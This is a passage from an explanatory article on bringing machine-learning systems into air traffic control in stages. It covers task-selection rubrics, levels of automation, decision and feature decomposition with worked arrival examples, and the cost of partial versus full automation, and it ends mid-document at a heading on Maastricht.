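# Introducing AI into human workflows in stages

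## Operators, workflows and the idea of staged introduction

Staged introduction means bringing a machine-learning system into skilled work one piece at a time. The system takes on the parts of the job it has learned, and the person who used to do the whole job keeps the rest. In *A Task Analysis for Automating Arrival Control*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) set out a method for doing this, which they developed at Reykjavik University for arrival control. This branch of air traffic control makes sure aircraft reach a runway with enough time between them.

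*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which presents a framework for human oversight, describes the air traffic controller's aim as turning a continuous flow of traffic into a manageable sequence, with aircraft landing safely and on time. Aircraft can't follow each other too closely because each leaves a wake vortex, a trail of rotating air that can endanger the one behind. According to the University of Oxford's *Arrival Management for Systemised Airspace*, the gaps can be shortest when aircraft of the same size land in a block. Holding aircraft in a queue gives the controller time to arrange a good landing order, but it causes delay and uses extra fuel.

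A learned system could first take over one part of an air traffic controller's job. It could predict landing times, identify pairs of aircraft that will come too close together, propose a speed change to the controller, or send that instruction directly to the pilot. It could do any of these in all weather or only on calm, dry days. The controller keeps the remaining work, so choosing what the system does also determines what the controller's job becomes.

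The *operator* is the trained person who does the job now, in this case the controller, and who receives the cases the system does not handle. The *workflow* is the sequence of decisions, actions and software steps that gets the job done. Bieger and Thórisson use *high-level task* for the whole job that someone has chosen to automate, before anyone splits it up.

*Coverage* is the share of cases or steps that the system handles without the operator. If 100 aircraft arrive in a morning and the system handles 60 of them unaided, its coverage is 60 percent, and the other 40 are *residual cases*. A coverage figure means little unless it is clear whether it counts cases or steps. For example, a system that predicts the landing time of all 100 aircraft and does nothing else covers one step completely and the others not at all.

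In a *deferral*, the system leaves a case to the operator, who then has to do the work. A *warning* is weaker. The system still produces its output but flags it as possibly unreliable in the present situation, and the operator has to decide whether to trust it.

The system learns its behaviour through training, unlike ordinary software, whose rules a programmer writes. In supervised learning, developers give the system many examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, and it learns to produce suitable outputs for new inputs. For arrival control, the examples could be past traffic situations paired with the instructions controllers gave. The system then learns to imitate those controllers, so its developers generally have to assume that the controllers decided well.

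Reinforcement learning does not need examples of right answers. The system tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a scoring function rates the results, for instance by deducting points for delay, wasted fuel or aircraft that come too close. Over many attempts the system shifts towards actions that score well, and because it is not copying anyone, it may become better than the people who do the job. Arrivals are hard to learn this way because a typical one lasts at least half an hour and involves few instructions, and a safe landing is poor evidence that the latest instruction was a good one. Researchers are still working on such difficulties. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, trained systems on a small set of actions and added a wrapper that produces realistic commands when the system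 is in use.

### The Reykjavik project

Iceland's aviation authority, Isavia, partly funded the 2018 report. Its stated goal was "safe and trustworthy automation for complex workflows", with an emphasis on trust because of the nature of the work. In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, a workshop paper from July 2018, Bieger and Thórisson pointed out that air traffic controllers have spent a century refining procedures meant to prevent every crash, not 99.999 percent of them. Even a system that outperforms people on average may go unused in such a field, because nobody can be sure it won't fail unpredictably. They concluded that automated functions should enter the workflow gradually, alongside a human controller, and that a single large system must not take over everything at once.

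The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) attributed the pressure to automate, despite that safety record, to the need for still better safety and efficiency (which may include smaller staffs), the availability of the technology, and the wish to support the controller. Bieger and Thórisson added that rules and directives in air traffic control can change from day to day. They wanted a system that could learn a new directive without programmers having to rewrite its code each time.

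Two of their requirements matter most for staged introduction. The user must be able to switch off each learned task separately, and the system must notify a human when it has low confidence in a situation or a decision. Both requirements are for a future design. The argument for gradualism rests on prudence, and neither paper measured whether a gradual start leads to fewer errors than a sudden one.

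The method divides the high-level task in three ways so that the system can enter the workflow gradually. Decision-based decomposition lists every decision in the task, each with its inputs, output, method and measure of success. Feature-based decomposition groups the situations in which a decision comes up by relevant variables, such as wind or rain, so that the system can learn each group separately. Functionality-based decomposition divides the task by the usable functions that developers add to the operator's software. These divisions also help a teacher plan a curriculum, the order in which the system encounters tasks and situations.

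### Choosing a task

Before any of this, someone has to choose the job. Bieger and Thórisson drew up a rubric for this with ten criteria, each graded from 0 to 10 with a note of the grader's confidence. They recommend that developers, clients and users fill it in together, roughly at first and then in more detail for the jobs that look promising.

Learnability is the likelihood that existing methods can learn the task. A 10 means the task is trivial, and the recommended score is 7 or 8 because a trivial task gains nothing from careful teaching. A task scores well on decomposability if it breaks into many subtasks that are useful on their own and shared by several larger tasks. Scalable complexity requires a very simple version of the task and a smooth path from there to the real job.

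Definability is how exactly people can state the task's inputs, outputs, method and evaluation. An instruction to stop planes from crashing, using all available expertise, would get a very low grade because a computer lacks the common sense to fill in what the instruction leaves out. Ease of evaluation is highest where a simple algorithm can score performance and lowest where judgement is wholly subjective. The data criterion covers both the amount of data and its content. The records should contain all the relevant variables, and preferably some instructive situations among the routine ones. The remaining criteria are whether the project could finish in time, how many teaching methods would suit the task, whether machine learning adds anything to ordinary programming, and how much Isavia wanted the result.

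The two researchers graded three candidates besides arrival control. Conflict resolution means keeping aircraft apart throughout the airspace, mostly by changing their course. Workload optimization would estimate whether a controller is bored or overstretched and adjust the work to suit. Directive adaptation would help controllers follow new rules.

| Criterion | Arrival control | Conflict resolution | Workload optimization | Directive adaptation |
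|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievability | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learnability | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Teachability | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Decomposability | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Scalable complexity | 9 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Definability | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Ease of evaluation | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Data availability | 9 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Benefit from machine learning | 6 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Desirability for Isavia | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
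| Overall | 8.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The two weak candidates failed for different reasons. Workload optimization has no simple version, because the human is the difficult part and can't be left out. In directive adaptation, each new directive is effectively a new task, and handling all possible directives would, according to the paper, require something close to a general AI.

The other two tasks, arrival control and conflict resolution, received similar overall grades. The overall grade is a judgement and need not equal the average of the ten individual grades, but the averages are also close, at 7.5 for arrival control and 7.2 for conflict resolution. Conflict resolution did better on learnability, benefit from machine learning and decomposability. The last is surprising because the project was about decomposition, yet Bieger and Thórisson chose arrival control, which they called "rather monolithic".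 Its main advantage was feasibility. In its simplest form it has one dimension, with aircraft speeding up or slowing down on their way to the runway, while conflict resolution needs at least two. Bieger and Thórisson were also choosing a test bed for developing their method, and they noted that the method might still suit the tasks they passed over. An aviation authority that wanted a working tool could reasonably weigh the same grades differently.

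Some of the grades are tentative. The 9 for data came with a confidence of 2, because the researchers had seen that Isavia kept a database but did not yet know how useful it was. The 8 for ease of evaluation is based on the idea that an algorithm could score the spacing of aircraft and the number of commands. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It assesses AI agents against a framework drawn from the basic training course for controllers, and argues that good controlling practice is hard to translate into numbers, so humans have to take part in the tests. Although that argument is about air traffic control as a whole, it suggests that the 8 fits a simplified arrival task better than the real one.

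The rubric also has no criterion for what happens to the operator. A more recent rubric, in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), includes the worker's skills, workload, situational awareness and enjoyment of the job. Irons, Cooper and colleagues tried their criteria on three scientific tasks, including genome annotation. Their rubric largely leaves out technical feasibility, such as whether training data exist, so an organisation would have some use for both rubrics.

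Bieger and Thórisson say the Reykjavik method is "likely to be overkill" for a fairly simple task that programmers can automate by hand, without any learning, and that nobody expects to change or automate further after deployment. Parts of arrival control may be close to this kind of task. Bieger and Thórisson thought existing planning algorithms could probably handle the planning fairly well, and that learning could help more with the predictions.

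No published results from a trained or deployed system can be found for the project. Besides the report and the workshop paper, there is a conference paper, *Task analysis for teaching cumulative learners*, which presents the three-way decomposition and applies it to a simplified arrival task. By May 2018 the researchers had procedures for measuring performance and learning speed on that simplified task, but the report contains no measurements.

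Their choice of technology may be part of the reason. They judged that deep neural networks failed nearly every requirement, partly because a network that learned one task after another would forget the first. They preferred two experimental reasoning systems, NARS and AERA. They estimated that a graduate student with expert help would need about a year to get NARS ready, and that AERA would take at least two years. The method therefore remains an analysis on paper, and evidence about how staged introduction works in practice has to come from other projects.

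### Levels of automation and ordinary rollouts

People easily confuse staged introduction with an older idea, the *level of automation*, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines as the amount of control or authority a system has for a given task. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank described the best-known scale, which has ten levels from fully manual work to a machine that completes the entire task alone. At the levels in between, as Irons and colleagues summarise, the machine may suggest, recommend or decide, and the human may choose, approve or veto. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by separating a task into four components: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A machine can have wide authority over one component and little over another.

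Two low settings on such a scale come up often in this subject. In *shadow mode*, the system records what it would have done while the operator does the work. In *copilot mode*, it proposes an action and the operator accepts or corrects it. Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) describes a possible use of copilot mode in its account of Project Bluebird, a collaboration between the British air traffic control provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. AI agents could monitor each sector of airspace and recommend instructions, and the controller would assess whether the instructions were appropriate.

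Authority and coverage can vary separately. A system that sent speed instructions to pilots on its own in calm weather, but deferred in all other conditions, would have a high level of automation and modest coverage. Its developers could extend it to rain without giving it more authority. A system that recommended an instruction for every aircraft in all weather, but never sent one, would have little authority and full coverage. Deferral involves both authority and coverage, because it returns a single case to manual control. The National Academies note that the level of automation for any function can, in principle, change over time.

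In an ordinary rollout, a company finishes a function and then gives it to more users or sites. A tool that predicts landing times might go to one control centre in January and to ten by June, and the controllers at the tenth would have the same decisions left to make as those at the first. The total number of cases the tool handles would rise tenfold, while its coverage at each centre would stay the same. When a firm announces that its system now handles far more cases, the increase may come from use at more sites or from greater coverage at each one.

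Some criticisms of levels of automation also apply to staged introduction. The National Academies report that critics say the scales assume a fixed division of labour and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders reply that the levels can change during operation, and that they give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning. This is a fair answer to the charge of rigidity but a weaker one to the worry about interchangeability, because a person who shares a job with a machine also has to read its output, enter data for it and keep track of what it is doing, however finely the job is divided.

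### The TRW study of 1973

An American study, carried out by the contractor TRW for the US Department of Transportation, had already tried to quantify this extra work. According to its summary volume, *Automation Applications in an Advanced Air Traffic Management System* (Mertes and Jenney, 1974), the study aimed to specify how much of a future system to automate and to estimate the people and machines it would need. The analysts divided air traffic management into 17 functions and then into 265 tasks. They recruited 32 raters with experience in fields such as systems engineering, computing and air traffic control, of whom 27 finished. The raters compared the demands of each task with a list of things machines do well, such as watching for infrequent events, without having to say whether a machine should do the task. Their combined scores ranked the tasks from most to least machine-like.

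Gaps in the ranking became the boundaries between five incremental levels. At the first level, machines do routine computation. At the second they also help people make decisions, for example by detecting conflicts and formulating possible solutions, and at the third they make routine decisions themselves. At the fourth they also relay routine messages to pilots, and at the fifth they do everything while people manage the machines. Each level adds tasks to the one before, so the scheme is closer to staged introduction than the Sheridan and Verplank scale is. But TRW assigned each task entirely to a person or a machine, and had no provision for a machine that handles a task in some weather and defers to a person in other conditions.

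The analysts' recommended level of automation gave machines 179 of the 256 tasks finally allocated, or 70 percent. People kept the emergencies and many of the exceptions, such as finding out what a pilot intends after a missed approach. They also took on reading displays, entering data and coordinating with one another, new work that the analysts called "induced tasks". TRW calculated that these would take up 60 percent of the remaining human workload. The figure came from estimates of how long each task takes and how often it occurs. The analysts had no running system to check these estimates against, and they described their work as theoretical.

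## Splitting a task into decisions

Bieger and Thórisson use the word "decision" for any step that turns information into a result. This includes sending an instruction to a pilot, which people would ordinarily call a decision, but also steps they would not, such as predicting when an aircraft will land, finding out whether a pilot could accept a lower speed, or updating the traffic picture when a new aircraft appears.

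In a decision-based decomposition, an analyst starts from scenarios, which are short accounts of how the work goes in typical circumstances, and picks out every decision in them. Each decision gets an entry with four parts. The *input* is the information that can or must go into the decision. The *output* is the result, which may be a message to a pilot or a number used in another decision. The *method* is how to get from the input to the output. It can be a series of calculations or, if nobody can do better, a loose description of an intuitive process. The *evaluation* is how to tell a good output from a bad one.

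In *Data Science and Digital Systems*, Lawrence (2019) treats decomposition as the first stage of designing any machine-learning system. He says designers should ask whether they can break the job into repetitive tasks with well-defined inputs and outputs, and whether a mathematical function can represent each task. He thinks it is easy for designers to worry about the type of model and neglect whether they have split the job sensibly.

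Most decisions depend on other decisions. If an analyst draws each decision as a point, with arrows to the decisions it uses, the result should be a *directed acyclic graph*. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the start, so no decision depends on its own answer. A tree is a simpler graph in which each lower decision contributes to only one higher decision.

Sharing a predictor saves work because the system has to learn the skill only once. In the full analysis of arrival control, predicted landing times are used to resolve conflicts, handle requests for a speed change, and respond to unexpected events. With a tree, developers would need three predictors, but they could train them in parallel, and Bieger and Thórisson thought a tree might be easier to deal with. Sharing also carries a risk, because a fault in the common predictor affects everything that depends on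 it, as does a well-meant change that suits only one of its uses.

### Simplified arrival control

To test their ideas, Bieger and Thórisson reduced arrival control to a fixed number of aircraft, each with an identifier, a speed and a distance to the runway. The system can tell an aircraft to speed up or slow down by 10 percent, which takes effect immediately. It earns 10 points for each landing and loses 1,000 if another aircraft lands within one minute. The task contains three lower-level decisions.

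| Decision | Input | Output | Method | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict arrival time | One aircraft's speed and distance | A time | Divide distance by speed | Difference from the landing time without any intervention |
| Detect conflict | Two predicted landing times | Yes or no | Compare the gap with the threshold | The same comparison |
| Resolve conflict | Data on the two aircraft and on their neighbours before and after | A speed change for one of the two, or nothing | Try speeding up the first, then slowing down the second | Change in the total amount of conflict among all aircraft |

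Suppose four aircraft are approaching to land (the numbers are invented). A will land in 8.5 minutes and D in 13.0. B is 60 km away and C is 62 km away, both flying at 360 km/h, or 6 km a minute. The system predicts that B will land at 10.0 minutes and C at 10.33. These times are a third of a minute apart, so the system detects a conflict.

The system first tries speeding B up to 396 km/h. B would then land at 9.09 minutes, well clear of C but only 0.59 minutes behind A. It rejects this and tries slowing C to 324 km/h. C would land at 11.48 minutes, which is 1.48 minutes after B and 1.52 before D. All the aircraft are clear, so the system sends the instruction to C.

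| | No action | Speed up B | Slow down C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lands (minutes) | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 |
| B lands | 10.00 | 9.09 | 10.00 |
| C lands | 10.33 | 10.33 | 11.48 |
| D lands | 13.00 | 13.00 | 13.00 |
| Smallest gap | 0.33 (B and C) | 0.59 (A and B) | 1.48 (B and C) |
| Total score | −960 | −960 | 40 |

Conflict resolution needed the other two decisions, prediction and the conflict check. To test the faster speed for B, it reran the prediction for B and then checked A and B for conflicts. To test the slower speed for C, it ran the prediction for C and checked C against both neighbours. In the graph, the top-level task has arrows to all three lower decisions, and conflict resolution has arrows to the other two.

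This arrangement lets developers work on one decision at a time. For instance, they can write ordinary code for the predictions and have the system learn only how to resolve conflicts. This task is so simple that they could write code for everything, since all three methods can be described in a sentence or two. The example illustrates the structure well but gives little indication of how learned decisions would fit together.

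The fuller analysis has 17 entries and splits conflict resolution into much smaller steps. The system chooses which conflict to work on, generates a possible solution, evaluates it, proposes it to the controller and the pilot, and issues the command if they agree. A developer could, for example, automate the evaluation of solutions and leave the controller to think of them.

### Errors that pass from one decision to the next

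If three decisions in a row are each right 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 97 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). For ten decisions, the figure is about 90 percent.

Errors in a real chain are seldom independent, but three decisions that each fail in 1 percent of cases will still all succeed in 97 to 99 percent of cases, depending on how much their failures overlap. The bigger concern is that a decision may fail more often on the inputs it actually receives. For example, a conflict detector that developers tested on correct landing times may do much worse on predicted ones.

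In the four-aircraft example, suppose B is really flying at 343 km/h instead of 360. It will land at about 10.5 minutes, half a minute later than predicted. The system still finds a conflict between B and C and slows C down, but C now lands 59 seconds after B. This incurs a 1,000-point penalty, although the conflict check and the resolution both followed their methods exactly. The total score doesn't show which step caused the penalty, but evaluating each step separately shows that the prediction for B was wrong by half a minute.

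Separate evaluation becomes harder when the system intervenes, because each prediction has to be compared with the time at which the aircraft would have landed without intervention. Once the system has slowed C down, nobody can observe that time for C outside a simulator. More frequent intervention therefore leaves less evidence for judging the system's predictions.

Later decisions can also make up for earlier errors. If every prediction is 20 seconds early, the gaps between aircraft are still correct, so the conflict check is unaffected. Developers could allow for poor predictions by raising the threshold to a minute and a half, although in the example that would rule out slowing C, which ends up 1.48 minutes behind B. Lawrence argues that the components of a complex system tend to evolve together, with downstream components correcting upstream errors. But if the predictions improve, the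 wider threshold would only waste runway time, so whoever upgrades one decision has to retest the decisions that depend on it.

The alternative is end-to-end training, in which developers train the whole chain at once on the final result. Lawrence thinks this can improve performance but makes the system harder for people to take apart, interpret and perhaps adapt. That is a serious drawback for staged introduction, because a controller can't switch off conflict resolution and keep the predictions if the system never produces a separate prediction.

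### Decisions about many aircraft at once

The rule for resolving conflicts covers only four aircraft: the pair in conflict and one neighbour on either side. If D were due at 12.0 minutes instead of 13.0, both options would fail. Speeding up B would still bring it too close to A, and slowing down C would put it only 0.52 minutes ahead of D. Bieger and Thórisson's instruction for this situation is to "do it anyway". The system can then treat C and D as a new conflict and slow D down to land at 13.33 minutes, which resolves the remaining conflict. In a longer queue, though, each repair can create a new conflict with the next aircraft, and a change that looks bad for one pair may be the best for the queue as a whole.

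In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) address the same difficulty for the en route part of a flight, which includes cruising at high altitude. Their program, Agent Mallard, is part of Project Bluebird and follows rules drawn from controllers' expertise rather than learned from data.

The first step was to reduce the number of choices. A controller can normally turn an aircraft onto any heading in steps of 5 degrees and send it to any of about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. Mallard works in airspace with fixed GPS-guided routes, each with a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. It chooses among lanes, levels and relative speeds. For example, if two aircraft are heading straight for each other, they can move to opposite lanes 7 nautical miles apart. The navigation standard keeps each aircraft within 1 nautical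 mile of its lane, so the two stay at least 5 nautical miles apart.

Mallard then treats each conflict as a problem between two aircraft, beginning with the earliest. It classifies the conflict by the aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed, then tries standard solutions in ranked order. After each attempt, it reruns a detailed simulation of the next hour for every aircraft in the sector, including wind variations, slow pilot responses and a loss of radio contact. If the solution causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that one too, up to three in succession. If it still has no safe plan, it undoes the latest change and tries the next solution on the list.

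This keeps the decisions small while checking their effect on everyone, but it takes more computation. With five possible solutions to each conflict, three conflicts in succession could require up to 125 combinations. If all of them fail, Mallard tries to gain time by sending the two aircraft to unoccupied levels, then alerts a human controller and defers the case to them. Kent and colleagues count any such case as a failure in their tests.

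The researchers have tested the program on only a small set of scenarios, in which it could resolve conflicts without creating new ones. They acknowledge that it may not be able to handle dense clusters of aircraft. They do not report how often it needs a controller's help in normal traffic, which would show how many cases a method based on pairs of aircraft leaves unresolved.

### Expertise that operators cannot state

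For some decisions, nobody can specify the method. In the full list for arrival control, Bieger and Thórisson describe the method for generating a possible solution as "intuition / try random values". For conflict resolution, the candidate task that scored better on decomposability, they left most of the methods to be determined. They evidently graded a task as highly decomposable if they could name its parts, even where they could not yet explain how a controller does them.

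A learning system can find a missing method for itself if the inputs, outputs and evaluation are right, but a missing input is more serious. Suppose a controller reacts to the hesitation in a pilot's voice without realizing it. If the list of inputs contains only speeds and positions, a system trained on it won't reproduce what the controller does. Bieger and Thórisson wanted analysts to record both conscious and subconscious decisions, but they gave no procedure for finding the subconscious ones.

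In their action-stacking experiments, Carvell and colleagues trained a system by scoring its results, so nobody had to explain how a controller picks a heading. They identified four basic behaviours of a controller: guiding an aircraft along its route, bringing it to the agreed level for leaving the sector, keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart even if no further instructions follow, and giving as few instructions as possible. The last is a standard for judging the other three. They trained the system to follow routes and avoid conflicts with two aircraft, and to change levels with one.

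The system could turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing, so it had five possible actions. If it chose to turn the same aircraft right seven times in a row, the wrapper paused the simulation and merged these choices into one instruction to turn right 70 degrees. For comparison, Carvell and colleagues trained another system with 37 possible actions, which could choose any turn of up to 90 degrees directly, in steps of 10.

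When the task included avoiding the other aircraft, the system with five actions had one loss of separation in 100 test runs, and the system with 37 actions had nine. Both had trained for more than 30 million steps, so the smaller choices seem to have made learning more efficient. The five-action system also averaged 81 instructions in a half-hour run, against 126 for the other. That is still one instruction every 22 seconds for two aircraft, which is far from how a controller works. The experiments also kept turns and level changes apart, though a controller uses both to solve the same conflict. Whether the learned behaviours would combine well is left to the next stage of the project.

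Kent and colleagues propose drawing out controllers' expertise by having them watch Mallard's solutions and either accept them or say what they would have done. Because the program displays how it classified a conflict and which solution it selected, a controller could object to the choice of solution without having to explain their whole approach to controlling. This seems more promising than an interview with a blank form, because people often find it easier to correct a proposal than to explain their own habits. It might also reveal that controllers disagree with one another, in which case the decision has no single right output to put in the template.

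### Dividing the controller's whole job

Controllers do much besides resolving conflicts. In 2022, Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues, in *The Automation Evolves*, analysed the work at the Karlsruhe control centre, which handles the upper airspace over part of Germany. At the German Aerospace Center, they were designing a "digital co-controller" that would allow one person to do the work of the usual team of two. With advice from an experienced former controller, they sorted the tasks into nine groups according to purpose:

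- keeping aircraft apart
- coordinating with other controllers
- monitoring traffic
- documenting actions
- following control procedures
- planning ahead
- dealing with non-standard situations
- optional services, such as giving pilots flight information
- organising the workstation, such as logging in and adjusting the display

The groups are broader than decisions in the Reykjavik sense, but Gerdes and colleagues also divided the tasks inside them, giving each task a separate level of automation for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In workshops, former controllers helped them assess four of the groups. Machines already acquired and analysed much of the information, but did little of the deciding or acting.

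Gerdes and colleagues plan three stages. Two controllers first receive better support tools, then a single controller works with more advanced tools, and finally the digital co-controller handles simple traffic by itself. From the first stage, conflict detection is at the top level of automation for acquiring and analysing information. Solving a conflict starts at level 2 of 6 for deciding and level 2 of 8 for acting, and reaches only level 4 on each by the last stage. The plan fully automates just one task, checking that a pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. Keeping aircraft apart therefore remains partly human work throughout, even though machines take over some of the steps almost completely.

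The software has the same kind of graph as simplified arrival control. A primitive service works without calling others. For example, the trajectory forecast needs only an aircraft's position and flight plan. A composite service calls other services, as the conflict checker does when it calls the trajectory forecast for both aircraft. Gerdes and colleagues also specify a fallback for each automated task. If automatic conflict resolution fails, the controller drags a point on the aircraft's displayed path until the path turns green, meaning it is free of conflicts.

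Gerdes and colleagues expect that if one function fails, the rest can carry on with minor drawbacks. This is plausible for a function near the top of the graph, but harder to believe of the trajectory forecast, because without it the conflict checker has nothing to compare. The more decisions depend on a lower one, the more work comes back to the controller when that one fails, and in this design a single person would have to do all of it. Gerdes and colleagues had not yet tested the concept in real-time simulations when they published it.

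### When partial automation costs less

The analyses of air traffic control show where a job could be divided, but an employer also has to decide how much of it is worth handing over. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a task as separate decisions that must meet a required accuracy. A radiologist, for example, decides whether a scan is normal, what the condition is and how severe it is. The employer chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for, and people do the remaining work.

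Let *W* be the cost of having people do the whole task, and *d* the share of their time that goes on parts an AI system could do in principle. The system saves a fraction *r* of that time, and *K* is the cost of building and running it. The total cost is then

*W* × (1 − *d* × *r*) + *K*

Both *r* and *K* rise with accuracy. When the system reaches the required accuracy, *r* is 1. Li and colleagues call this full automation, even if people still do other parts of the task.

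They measure *r* as the share of uncertainty the system removes. Suppose a worker has to sort an object into one of eight equally likely categories, without mistakes. That takes three yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities. If the system narrows the choice to two categories, it has answered two of the three questions, so *r* is two-thirds.

Accuracy gets more expensive as it rises, because each further improvement takes more data and computing than the last. Partial automation costs less than full automation when the extra cost of reaching the required accuracy is greater than the labour it would save:

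*K*(full) − *K*(partial) > *W* × *d* × (1 − *r*)

It also has to cost less than leaving the task to people, so *K*(partial) must be below *W* × *d* × *r*. An employer should keep improving the system until the next improvement costs more than the wages it saves. If the system has not reached the required accuracy by then, people should keep the rest of the task.

Suppose an employer pays people $100,000 to do a task that a system could in principle do entirely. For $30,000, the employer can buy a system that saves 80 percent of the labour, leaving $20,000 in wages and a total cost of $50,000. A system accurate enough to do the whole task costs $70,000. Full automation would therefore cost another $40,000 to save $20,000 in wages, so the employer should stop at 80 percent. But if ten such employers share the cost of either system, full automation is cheaper, at $7,000 each compared with $23,000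 for partial automation ($3,000 for the system and $20,000 in wages).

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the American economy. They used a survey of 3,778 people and experiments on how accuracy improves with data, computing and model size. If each firm builds its own system, they estimate that the work worth automating accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation.

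If whole industries shared systems, however, airport security screeners could hand over 24 percent of their working time, almost all of it through full automation, because most of their visual tasks involve telling apart only a few kinds of object. Zoologists could hand over about 6 percent, all of it through partial automation, because identifying wildlife can involve more than 250 categories. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome, not just a step towards full automation. Their results support this better for complicated tasks, and for firms that build their own systems, than for simple tasks with a shared system.

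The model may also understate the cost of partial automation. Li and colleagues assume that a person's work shrinks in proportion to the uncertainty the system removes, and they allow no time for induced tasks, which made up most of the remaining human workload in TRW's estimate. The model may also overstate the cost because it does not account for shared decisions. It requires a separate system, with its own data and training, for each visual part of a task. An employer who could reuse one prediction in several places, as in arrival control, would pay less for each further step of automation.

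The required accuracy is the hardest number to supply for air traffic control. Li and colleagues took theirs from workers' estimates of how often people doing the job usually make mistakes, and they counted only wages as savings. That may be reasonable for sorting luggage, but a single air traffic control error could kill people. An aviation authority would therefore have to include the harm from errors in the calculation, and the cheapest division of labour could be quite different.

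## Splitting situations by their features

The same decision is much harder in some situations than in others. On a calm, dry day, a system can predict a landing time fairly well from an aircraft's position, speed and flight plan. In a storm, it must also account for how the wind changes along the route and how rain affects the approach. Feature-based decomposition lets the system learn the easier situations first.

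The *features* are the variables that distinguish one situation from another. Bieger and Thórisson planned four groups of situations for predicting arrival times: no wind or rain, wind only, rain only, and everything combined. They expected the system to learn faster in this order. It could also start work earlier, handling the groups it had learned and warning the controller or deferring to them in the rest.

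Suppose an airport has 1,000 arrivals a month, divided as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Group | Arrivals | Coverage once the system has learned this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dry | 700 | 70% |
| Windy and dry | 150 | 85% |
| Calm and rainy | 100 | 95% |
| Windy and rainy | 50 | 100% |

If each of the first three groups takes two months to learn and the last takes a year, learning all four takes 18 months. By then, a system that starts work after learning the first group will have made 14,500 predictions, while one that has to wait for the last group will have made none.

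These percentages are monthly averages and apply only to predicting landing times. Wind and rain tend to occur together. In the example, it rains during a quarter of the windy arrivals but only an eighth of the calm ones. The 50 arrivals that a system with 95 percent coverage leaves out might all come on two stormy afternoons, when the controller would have to make every prediction.

### Features that interact

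Once the system has learned wind and rain separately, it is tempting to let it handle the last 50 arrivals as well. Suppose an aircraft needs 30 minutes to land on a calm, dry day, 33 in wind and 32 in rain. Adding the two delays gives 35 minutes for wind and rain together. But pilots can accept less crosswind on a wet runway, so the combination may force arrivals onto a different runway and take 42 minutes. The extra 7 minutes are the *interaction* between the two features:

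*T*(both) − *T*(wind) − *T*(rain) + *T*(neither) = 42 − 33 − 32 + 30 = 7

Developers can get every number in this sum except *T*(both) from the first three groups. More data from windy, dry days would not help them find it, so they have to test the system on windy, rainy arrivals before they let it handle them. If its errors there are small, the system may need no further training, but developers can't know that before testing it.

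Bieger and Thórisson wanted the groups of features to be independent if possible. They saw the difficulty of this in the hierarchical X classifier system, a learning method that gives separate groups of input variables to separate learning agents. The method seemed to work only when exactly one group mattered to the answer, which isn't the case in a storm, where wind and rain both matter.

The number of combinations also grows exponentially. With *n* features that are each present or absent, there are 2 to the power *n* combinations, so two features give 4 and ten give 1,024. If each of the ten can be absent, moderate or strong, there are 59,049.

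Most of these combinations are rare, so a system can start by learning a few and still cover most arrivals. Suppose each of ten features is present in 10 percent of arrivals, independently of the others. About 35 percent of arrivals then have none of the features, and 39 percent have exactly one. A system that has learned only these 11 combinations covers 74 percent of arrivals, and learning all 45 pairs would bring it to 93 percent. The other 968 combinations make up the remaining 7 percent, or about 70 arrivals a month, so most of them would not appear in a month's records. Developers would have to create them in a simulator or leave them to the controller.

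### Boundaries declared in advance

Makers of automated vehicles use a similar boundary, the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions they have designed a driving system for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. De Rooij (2025) points out in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* that several companies are trying to build cars that drive themselves completely within such limits, without first automating part of the driving everywhere. Driverless trains have run this way for decades, often on tracks separated from other traffic. The European plan for modernising air traffic management includes a comparable level of automation, at which the machine makes every decision within a "predefined scope" and a person supervises it outside that scope.

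Feature-based decomposition can give each decision its own boundary, whereas an operational design domain applies to a whole driving system. This lets developers introduce a decision early, but a chain of decisions covers only the situations that all of them cover. If landing-time prediction works in dry weather, calm or windy, and conflict resolution works in calm weather, wet or dry, the two together cover only the 700 calm, dry arrivals.

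Declaring a boundary in advance lets controllers and regulators inspect it before the system starts work. The alternative is to have the system itself detect unfamiliar situations. A declared boundary is only as good as the features that define it, though, and someone has to decide exactly where it lies. If wind counts as calm up to 10 knots, arrivals at 9 and 11 knots fall into different groups although they are almost the same, and a small measurement error could put either in the wrong group. Developers can leave a margin by training the system on winds up to 13 knots but using it only up to 10.

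A feature that nobody measures is more dangerous. If the system receives data on wind and rain but not on ice, it will put an icy runway on a still morning in the calm, dry group, where people trust it most.

A case can also change group while the system is handling it. For example, it may start to rain while an aircraft is approaching. If the case stays in its original group, the system may be working in conditions it has not learned to handle. If the case moves, the controller has to take over partway through, perhaps several times if the wind hovers around 10 knots. Developers can reduce the switching by setting two thresholds, so that the system, for instance, hands the case over above 10 knots and takes it back only below 7.

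### "Basic" flights at Maastricht

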